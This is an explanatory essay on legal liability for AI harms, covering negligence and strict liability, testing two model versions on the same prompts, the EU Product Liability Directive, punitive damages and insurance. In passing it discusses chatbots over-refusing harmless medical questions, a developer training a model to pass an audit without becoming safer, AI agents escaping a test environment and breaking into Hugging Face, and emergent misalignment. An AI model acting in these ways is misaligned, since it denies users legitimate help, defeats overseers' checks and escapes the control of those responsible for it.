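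The condition about negligence is harder to satisfy, because careful developers' models fail too. Suppose a fifth of conversations are with carelessly trained models. If those models fail ten times as often as carefully trained ones, they account for about 71% of failures. If they fail only twice as often, they account for 33%. The doctrine therefore works only for kinds of failure that careful training makes much less frequent, and the greater the reduction, the more reasonable it is to infer negligence when such a failure happens.

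A single invented fact would rarely be enough to infer negligence, but an AI agent's escape from a supposedly closed test environment might be, since ordinary engineering checks should keep the agent in. Even then, the developer could show what precautions it took, and the jury would decide whether they rebutted the inference. Traynor thought this approach roundabout. He argued that if juries could find negligence whatever the evidence of care, courts were already imposing strict liability and should say so.

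### Comparing two versions on the same prompts

A plaintiff who accepts that the model worked as built has to challenge its design. Under the 1998 Restatement, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer. An expert in a car case might propose a stronger door, whereas the alternative to a chatbot's design may already exist as another version of the same model.

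An expert would choose prompts like those that real users send, before seeing any results, and give each prompt to both versions with the same settings. People who don't know which version wrote which answer would then mark the failures. Suppose 10,000 prompts give these results:

| | Version B fails | Version B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Version A fails | 10 | 50 |
| Version A passes | 10 | 9,930 |

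Version A failed 60 times and Version B 20 times. On 50 prompts only Version A failed, and on 10 only Version B did. If the two were equally safe, those 60 prompts should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than one time in a million. Sampling makes individual answers unpredictable, but it doesn't prevent anyone from measuring the difference in failure rates.

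Very rare failures are harder to compare. If Version A fails once in 100,000 prompts and Version B is five times safer, testing each on a million prompts might produce ten failures from A and two from B. If the versions were equally safe, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. The expert would probably use prompts that provoke more failures, and the developer could object that the versions might compare differently in ordinary use.

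The plaintiff can also replay the conversation that led to the harm. If Version A repeats the dangerous reply in 300 of 1,000 attempts and Version B in three, the plaintiff can much more easily argue that Version B would have prevented this particular injury, not just some injuries. Replaying the conversation requires a copy of the old model. Escola's bottle was gone by the time of the trial, but a developer can keep a retired model, and a judge can order it to do so.

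A developer has two good replies. The first is that Version B was worse in other ways, such as refusing many harmless questions or costing far more to run. Comparing the same model with and without a particular safeguard leaves fewer such differences. The second is that Version B didn't exist yet, though a plaintiff may be able to show that the methods were already known.

In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using improvements made after an injury to prove a defect. But if the defendant disputes that a precaution was feasible, a judge may admit such evidence to prove that it was. So if a developer tells the jury its model couldn't have been made safer, the judge may admit evidence of a later update that made it safer.

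### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, settles some of these questions for Europe. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date in May. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a product that is substantially modified, including through an update or an AI system's continuous learning, counts as new.

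The Directive makes software a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, who are liable for defects regardless of fault. However, its preamble excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book. A company could argue that a chatbot's answer is information. The claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that generated it, much as the court in Garcia separated Character.AI's design from its ideas. European courts will have to decide between these arguments.

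The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or invasions of privacy on their own, and only people, not companies, can claim. It would suit a family like the Raines, but it offers little to Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely accused of murder, or to Hugging Face. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring back separate rules on AI liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

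In Europe, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which can include predictable misuse by children. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that the chatbot makes mistakes would count for much less than it did in *Walters*. The comparison of two versions would be useful evidence in Europe too, but it wouldn't be enough alone, because a product isn't defective solely because a better one exists.

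The preamble states that a company that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should stay liable for the harm it causes. This comes close to rejecting the defence that developers can't control their models' outputs. But the passage is about products that learn after sale, and most chatbots' models don't change between releases. The preamble also isn't binding, and the binding articles still require a defect. A claimant would probably do better to rely on the rule that a manufacturer can't escape liability because a defect arose after release if the cause was software still within its control.

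### What the claimant has to prove in Europe

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive helps in several ways. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, which could include its measured failure rates. The court must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage;
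- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A chatbot that urges a child to commit suicide might qualify, but a subtly wrong drug dose would be harder to call obvious.

If a product is defective and the damage is of a kind the defect typically causes, the court must presume that the defect caused it. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to explain the model's inner workings. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, so good test records are still useful to a developer.

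The Directive also rules out protections that a16z wants from American legislators. Contracts and national laws can't cap a company's liability to the victim, and when several companies are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce a company's liability, although the victim's own fault can.

### Which states have adopted it

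Member states had until 9 December to put the Directive into national law, and many were running late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other states had draft laws. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since joined the states that have adopted the directive. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the government published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) notes that the German law expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems. A directive generally can't create obligations for private companies until a state adopts it, so victims in the late states may have to rely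 on older rules for a while.

### The development risk defence

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer can still escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it released the product or while it still controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't rely on having failed to read the research or run the tests.

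States can depart from this rule. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence and that Hungary limits it for medicines. Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland for a defect that the defence would excuse in Germany.

Known randomness shouldn't qualify for the defence, which applies only if nobody could have discovered the defect. Developers have been telling users for years that their models' answers are probabilistic and sometimes false. They may not know which conversation will go wrong, but they know that some will. The defence also doesn't cover a known defect that nobody can fix. A developer in that position may have an argument under comment k in the United States, but the Directive has no general exception for products that can't be made safe.

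A developer has a much better excuse for a surprising effect of training than for a failure whose rate it could predict. A company that had caused emergent misalignment in January 2025 could have said that specialists didn't yet know about it. That excuse would have weakened a month later, when researchers published the effect, because a developer that can still update its model still controls it. The effect is now well known, so the excuse is weaker still for models released today.

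The defence looks weak if a developer uses it for a failure too rare for any affordable test to find, because the Directive refers to the state of knowledge and not to the cost of testing. No court has yet applied the new wording.

The developer's more promising argument is that a model with a low failure rate isn't defective. People aren't entitled to expect a chatbot that never makes a mistake. One bad recipe in 100,000 wouldn't make it unsafe, but one lethal drug dose in 100,000 medical answers might, especially if an inexpensive check would have caught it.

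## Which liability rules reward investment in control

How often a model fails depends partly on how much its developer spends on prevention, and that spending depends on who pays for the harm. In an invented example for comparing liability rules, a chatbot causes 1,000 harms a year, each costing its victim $100,000. The developer can take up to three measures, in order, and each halves the remaining harms. Measure A might be better training, B a program that checks risky answers, and C human review of those answers.

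| Measures taken | Cost of measures | Harms a year | Cost of harms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1,000 | $100m | $100m |
| A | $30m | 500 | $50m | $80m |
| A and B | $50m | 250 | $25m | $75m |
| A, B and C | $70m | 125 | $12.5m | $82.5m |

A and B together give the lowest total cost. Adding C would spare another 125 people, but it would cost $20m to prevent $12.5m of harm. This assumes that $100,000 fairly measures each victim's harm. At $200,000, C would be worth taking too.

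### One developer under four rules

Assume at first that every victim sues, that anyone with a valid claim recovers the full $100,000, and that the developer cares only about its own costs.

| Rule | Measures taken | Developer pays | Victims bear | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | $0 | $100m | $100m |
| Negligence, judged by industry custom | A | $30m | $50m | $80m |
| Negligence, judged by achievable control | A and B | $50m | $25m | $75m |
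| Strict liability | A and B | $75m | $0 | $75m |

With no liability, the developer's cheapest choice is to do nothing. A company might still worry about losing customers, but *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains why that may not be enough. If diners know how common food poisoning is in general but can't tell which kitchens are clean, a clean restaurant can't charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to pay for cleanliness. Chatbot users are in much the same position unless someone publishes failure rates they can compare. Even good published rates would do little for Mark Walters, who was harmed, if at all, by what a chatbot told someone else.

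Suppose that most developers take only Measure A. Under the custom rule, a developer that does the same owes its victims nothing. Adding Measure B would make victims $25m better off, but it would cost the developer $20m and save it nothing. If every developer reasons this way, the custom never improves.

A court that judged by achievable control would require each measure that costs less than the harm it prevents. Stopping at A would then cost the developer $80m, including $50m in damages, so it adopts B as well. Strict liability leads to the same choice because the developer pays every cost in the example, so the cheapest option for the company is also the cheapest for society. Under both rules, 250 people are still harmed each year, and the rules differ only in who bears the $25m cost of that harm.

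In the general model in *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), the best level of care minimises x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm it does. Strict liability leads a company to choose that level, and so does negligence if courts set the standard of care there.

That condition is hard for a court to meet. Under strict liability, the court has to observe the harm and decide whether the model caused it. Under negligence, it must also determine what the developer did and what the developer should have done, which requires knowing the cost and effect of each measure. The court's mistakes about this directly affect the developer's behaviour. If a court wrongly required C, the developer would adopt it, because complying would cost $70m, while stopping at A and B would cost $75m including damages.

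Causation can still be hard to prove under strict liability. Some users of a popular chatbot would kill themselves whatever it said, and a developer that had to pay for those deaths would have too strong a reason to withdraw the product.

Strict liability also affects how much people use the chatbot. If it has a million users, the 250 remaining harms cost an average of $25 per user. Under negligence, the price doesn't have to cover that $25, so someone who values the chatbot at only $10 more than it costs to run will still use it. Shavell's example is a driver who goes out on a whim because careful drivers don't pay for the pedestrians they hit. Under strict liability, the $25 becomes part of the price.

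Users can also prevent some harms, such as by checking an answer before acting on it. Strict liability can allow for this by denying damages to careless users. But Shavell proves that no rule based only on how careful each side was can also make both sides limit their activity properly. If users' choices matter more than the developer's, negligence may be the better rule. This reason for preferring negligence is much weaker when the victim took no part in the conversation.

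### A careful driver who sneezes

Shavell also considers people who can't fully control what they do at a given moment. A driver can choose to be attentive and still swerve because of a sneeze. Courts sometimes hold careful drivers liable because they can see the swerve but not how attentive the driver usually is. Drivers therefore tend to take more care than is worthwhile to protect themselves.

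Similarly, a chatbot's words depend partly on the training its developer chose and partly on random sampling, so a jury that judged the developer by one terrible reply might mistake bad luck for carelessness. But an expert can replay the conversation many times and count how often the model fails, which nobody can do with a driver's last thousand miles.

### When most victims recover nothing

Many victims will never recover damages. Some won't know that a chatbot was involved, and others won't be able to afford a lawyer or prove what happened. If victims recover only 30% of their losses, the developer's costs under strict liability look like this:

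| Measures taken | Cost of measures | Damages paid | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $30m | $30m |
| A | $30m | $15m | $45m |
| A and B | $50m | $7.5m | $57.5m |
| A, B and C | $70m | $3.75m | $73.75m |

The developer does nothing, and the total cost to society goes back to $100m. Strict liability is therefore no guarantee of investment in control.

The usual remedy in economic theory is to increase the damages. If an injurer pays in only a fraction q of the cases in which it should, Shavell would multiply damages by 1/q. With q at 30%, each successful victim would receive about $333,000, and the developer would again choose A and B. But the court would have to estimate how many victims never recovered anything, and court records contain little about them. The developer's own monitoring might be the best evidence, which gives the developer a reason not to monitor.

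Negligence preserves the incentive to invest better than strict liability does when victims recover moderately less than they lost. If they recover 70% of their losses, a developer under strict liability will stop at A, which costs it $65m, against $67.5m for A and B. Under negligence judged by achievable control, the developer will still take both measures, because adding B frees it from all liability and lowers the cost of taking both to $50m. If victims recover only 30%, however, doing nothing is cheapest under both rules.

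The usual standard of proof, more likely than not, creates another gap. If the developer took A and carelessly omitted B, each of the 500 victims can show only a 50% chance that B would have helped, so all 500 lose and the developer has no reason to take B.

Shavell discusses an alternative called proportional liability, mainly for cases such as a cancer that may or may not have come from a company's pollution. The defendant pays a share of the loss equal to the probability that it caused the loss. Here each of the 500 victims would receive $50,000. Stopping at A would cost the developer $55m, more than the $50m for both measures, so it would also adopt B. The court would have to estimate how much B reduces harm, and comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts is a good way to do so.

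### Rewards for not knowing

A rule that excuses harm the developer didn't know how to control can make it cheaper not to investigate. Suppose a $1m test would reveal that a chatbot recommends dangerous drug doses, and a $4m fix would prevent $10m of harm. If the court excuses failures the developer hadn't discovered, testing and fixing costs the developer $5m and not testing costs it nothing. Under strict liability, not testing costs it $10m, so it saves $5m by testing and fixing the chatbot.

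Courts can create the same incentive by defining foreseeability too narrowly. One of Shavell's examples is a dog that drinks nitroglycerin left at a mine and explodes, injuring people nearby. Shavell objects to excusing such freak accidents as unforeseeable because courts have trouble telling which accidents were foreseeable and the excuse weakens the incentive to find out. He adds that any accident looks almost impossible when described in enough detail.

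*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law and AI agents, argues against excusing a developer on the ground that the path from its model to the injury was novel, complex or obscure. This seems right where testing could have revealed the general danger, but less convincing for a surprise like emergent misalignment before researchers had reported it.

A negligence rule can deal with deliberate ignorance by treating the failure to test as a breach in itself, but it is worse at rewarding research into new methods. Suppose the developer that already has A and B could spend $5m on research that would cut the cost of C from $20m to $5m. Under strict liability, it would spend $10m on the research and C and avoid $12.5m in damages, so the research pays. Under negligence, it already owes no damages. If the research succeeded, a court would start to require C, because C would then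 cost less than the harm it prevents. The developer would have spent the same $10m without reducing the damages it owes.

Missing records cause a similar problem. A victim may need to know which version of the model answered, what hidden instructions it had and how it performed in tests. If victims without those records can prove negligence only 30% of the time, the developer again pays $30m if it does nothing, and it has a reason to keep poor records.

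A court could shift the burden of proof to whoever holds, or should hold, the logs. The developer would have to prove that it took measures A and B, and would pay for the harm if it couldn't. A careful developer with good records would spend $50m on the measures and win its case. The judge would only have to check whether the records exist, whether they are complete and what they show, which is much easier than reconstructing a model's development without them. The EU's new directive partly shifts the burden by presuming a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence.

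A developer can keep old models, instructions and test results without keeping every conversation, and can preserve a particular conversation once someone complains about it. This reduces the privacy risk of keeping records, since people tell chatbots things they would not want a company to store for years. Shifting the burden of proof would hurt a careful company that lost its files, but that seems reasonable because only the company can prevent the loss.

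### The case against strict liability

Strict liability could drive a useful chatbot off the market, because its developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose the chatbot earns $60m a year before the cost of safety measures and damages, and gives users another $80m of value that they don't pay for. Under strict liability the developer's costs are $75m, so it loses $15m and shuts the chatbot down, even though society would be $65m better off with it. Under negligence the developer pays $50m and stays in business. A company that could raise its prices might survive under either rule, but raising prices is difficult for a company that offers its chatbot free.

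The same imbalance can make models refuse too much. Suppose refusing all medical questions would cost the developer $5m in lost business and prevent $10m of harm, but deprive users of good advice worth $30m. Under strict liability, the developer would have its model refuse, because it must pay for the harm from dangerous answers while users generally can't sue over a refusal. Competition limits this, since users can switch to a more helpful chatbot, unless every developer has the same incentive. Negligence is better in principle because a court would not require a refusal that does more harm than good. In practice, a developer unsure of the standard might refuse anyway.

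It is less clear that strict liability favours large companies. A small developer that causes ten harms a year would owe $1m, and it would not have to buy measures designed for a company a hundred times its size. One very large claim could bankrupt it but not a rich competitor. But bankruptcy also protects small companies, because a start-up with $5m in assets can risk causing $500m of harm and lose no more than $5m. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and Shavell shows that it will usually take too little care.

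Legal costs may be the most serious objection. Shavell cites estimates, published between 1985 and 2000, that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. At that rate, paying $25m to the 250 remaining victims would cost at least another $25m. The total under strict liability would then be at least $100m, no better than with no liability. Negligence should produce fewer lawsuits, but each is likely to cost more because the two sides argue about care, and Shavell finds neither rule clearly cheaper. Standard payments for common injuries could reduce legal costs, though they would suit physical injuries such as a broken arm better than harm to reputation.

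Lawsuits over car accidents may do little to improve safety. They made up about half of American tort litigation when Shavell wrote, and he conjectures that much of this litigation may be wasted because fear of injury and prosecution already makes drivers careful. Liability probably matters more to an AI company, whose executives are in no physical danger when its chatbot gives a stranger bad advice.

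### Risky agents without intentions

Unlike negligence and strict liability, some claims depend on what someone intended. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) raises the concern that companies could escape those claims by using AI, since a language model has no intentions of the human kind. It proposes that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies behind the program would have to meet an objective standard of care, which they generally could not lower by replacing a human with a machine.

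Ayres and Balkin apply this to false accusations by treating the model as a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. Its designers would have a duty to choose training material carefully, filter out harmful output, test thoroughly and keep updating the system as problems appear. Warning users would not excuse a poor design. A court would have to examine how the developer built and maintained the model, but not anyone's state of mind.

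The duties to test and update address deliberate ignorance, because a developer that never looked for a failure would already be in breach. The proposal is less clear about how much care is enough, because "reasonable" could mean what other companies do or what they could achieve. In the example, the first meaning corresponds to A alone and the second to A with B.

Ayres and Balkin would also drop the actual malice standard for statements that an AI generates. The standard exists because people who fear lawsuits say less about public affairs. A program doesn't fear lawsuits, but its developer does, and might have its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians if it could be liable for honest errors about them. Ayres and Balkin answer that the law doesn't protect a malicious liar just because listeners want to hear the lie. This is true, but the actual malice standard protects honest mistakes,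 which a chatbot's readers would have to tolerate in return for freer discussion.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. It relies on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and formed strategies. To apply the factors, a court would need a detailed record of what the agent did. The factors might help the plaintiffs suing over the Hugging Face break-in, who have to prove knowledge, but only if the court also attributed the agents' knowledge to OpenAI. They would be of little help to someone harmed by an invented fact, because an AI can invent a fact without pursuing any goal.

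### Complaints and audits

Legislators could instead make a developer liable only for errors that recur after someone has reported them and the developer has had time to respond. A court would have to look at what the complaint said, when it arrived, what the developer did and whether the error came back. This is probably the easiest of these rules to apply.

Holding developers liable only for errors already reported to them gives them little incentive to improve the model as a whole. If 200 of the 1,000 harms repeat a reported error, the developer can save at most $20m by preventing them. It would pay $2m for a program that blocks reported falsehoods, but not $30m for better training. The rule suits a case like *Starbuck*, where the same accusation appeared several times, but it doesn't help a family that first learned of the danger through a death.

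Developers would also receive dishonest complaints. A politician could report a true story as false, and the developer might find it cheaper to block the story than to investigate. The rule would work better if developers had to act only on complaints that included some evidence. Developers should not be able to avoid receiving notice by making complaints hard to submit.

A safe harbour would protect developers that meet a set standard from some or all liability. If the developer escaped all liability once independent auditors certified that the chatbot would cause no more than 250 harms a year, it would take A and B and then stop. With a limit of 500, it would take only A. The legislature would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved, and the industry would argue against each change.

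Auditors could not measure such a rate directly. If the chatbot has a billion conversations a year, 250 harms is one in four million. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 12 million tests without a failure. Auditors would instead have to measure something more common, such as unsafe replies to people in crisis, and estimate how often those lead to injury. A developer might also train its model to do well on the audit without making it safer for real users. The court would therefore have to check that the certified model was the one the victim used, and that the tests resembled real conversations.

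A safe harbour has one clear advantage over ordinary negligence because it rewards developers for measuring their failures. A more limited version could keep that advantage by protecting certified developers only from increased damages, so that victims could still claim basic compensation. If enough victims recovered that compensation, the developer would still gain from reducing the 250 harms further.

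### Harms too large to pay for

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the proposed Illinois shield, is mainly concerned with disasters that no company could pay for. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing the most advanced models with blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law imposes strict liability on such activities because they are uncommon and remain very dangerous even when people are careful.

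Weil's comparison concerns building frontier models, which few companies do, so a developer's reply that AI is no longer uncommon would not settle the matter. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) altogether rejects the requirement that an activity be uncommon. It is hard to see why a danger should be treated more leniently because more people create it.

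Strict liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds what it can pay. Weil's essay in Noema gives the example of an AI that kills a million people. Its developer would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, so it has no financial reason to prevent an even higher toll.

A hypothetical company has $10bn in assets and insurance, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100m a year, but the company expects to pay only $1m. A $20m measure that halved the risk would be worth $50m to society but only $500,000 to the company.

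Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would use punitive damages to "pull forward" the missing liability. A company would pay them when its model caused a smaller harm of a kind linked to the larger danger. If the chance of such a near miss were 1 in 50 each year, punitive damages of $4.95bn for each one would add the missing $99m a year in expected liability. If the $20m measure also halved the chance of a near miss, it would now save the company $50m a year, so the company would buy it.

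The court would have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that has never happened, and how closely it is related to the case at hand. It would be very hard to base these figures on evidence rather than guesswork. If one expert put the probability at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the punitive damages could differ a hundredfold. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* proposes that researchers lay the groundwork for these estimates, but a judge would need researchers to agree far more closely than they are likely to.

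Punitive damages could also lead developers to prevent near misses without making the disaster less likely. A $5m measure that did this would be the better purchase for the company, since it would avoid $99m in expected punitive damages. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might eliminate near misses without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would give heavy weight to how far preventing near misses tends to reduce that risk. On that test, the escape of OpenAI's agents seems a good candidate for punitive damages, because better containment would help against both small and large escapes, while an invented accusation of embezzlement seems a poor one.

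American law would have to change for any of this to happen, since it limits punitive damages and usually requires proof of negligence. In a piece published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil acknowledges that some dangers might not produce a near miss first, and that liability can't sensibly make one laboratory pay for pushing its rivals into a reckless race. Even so, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. His case is persuasive for frequent harms that a court can count, but less so for a disaster without precedent, because a court has to wait for a near miss while a regulator can demand precautions before anyone is hurt.

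### What insurers can see

Compulsory insurance would help when companies can't pay damages. According to an announcement by Harvard College (2026), Weil's proposals now include insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Insurance rewards control if the insurer can see which measures the developer has taken. It can then charge $100m for the chatbot with no measures, $50m with A and $25m with A and B. The developer's costs are the same as under strict liability, so it takes both measures. If the insurer can't see the measures and charges everyone the same, A costs the developer $30m and saves it nothing. Shavell warns that compulsory cover further weakens the incentive to take care in this situation. The court's job would be the same as under strict liability, but the insurer would have to judge the developer's precautions.

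Frequent harms would soon give an insurer a claims history on which to base premiums. After 1,000 claims in a year, it could raise the next year's premium without understanding anything about the model. It would have no such history for a rare disaster.

Many American insurers have been excluding AI from ordinary business policies in 2026. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. The count covers filings rather than policies, so it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

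The Insurance Services Office, which writes model policies for the industry, published the standard wording for these exclusions in July 2025. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. If a builder used AI for a single estimate, this exclusion could apply to a later claim on the whole project. At the time of the count, no state-approved policy was available to fill the gap.

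These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, not the companies that train it. They may make those businesses more cautious, but they don't reward them for choosing a safer model, because they apply equally to a model that fails once in a hundred answers and one that fails once in a million. A discount for a low failure rate would do far more to encourage control.

The market is also less settled than the count suggests. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over whether a claim is covered. A developer or deployer with such a policy can't tell how much of its own money is at risk, so the policy does little to help it decide how much to spend on prevention.

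For the largest harms, enough insurance may not exist. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, and Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes its warning that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the filing also warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. But Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover a smaller loss in full, a $1.5bn copyright settlement.

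If insurers won't fully cover catastrophic harm, a law requiring full cover could stop even the most careful developer from operating. Requiring only the cover that insurers will sell would leave victims to bear the rest of the loss. Legislators could start by requiring cover for frequent harms, because insurers can learn from those claims and charge careful developers less.
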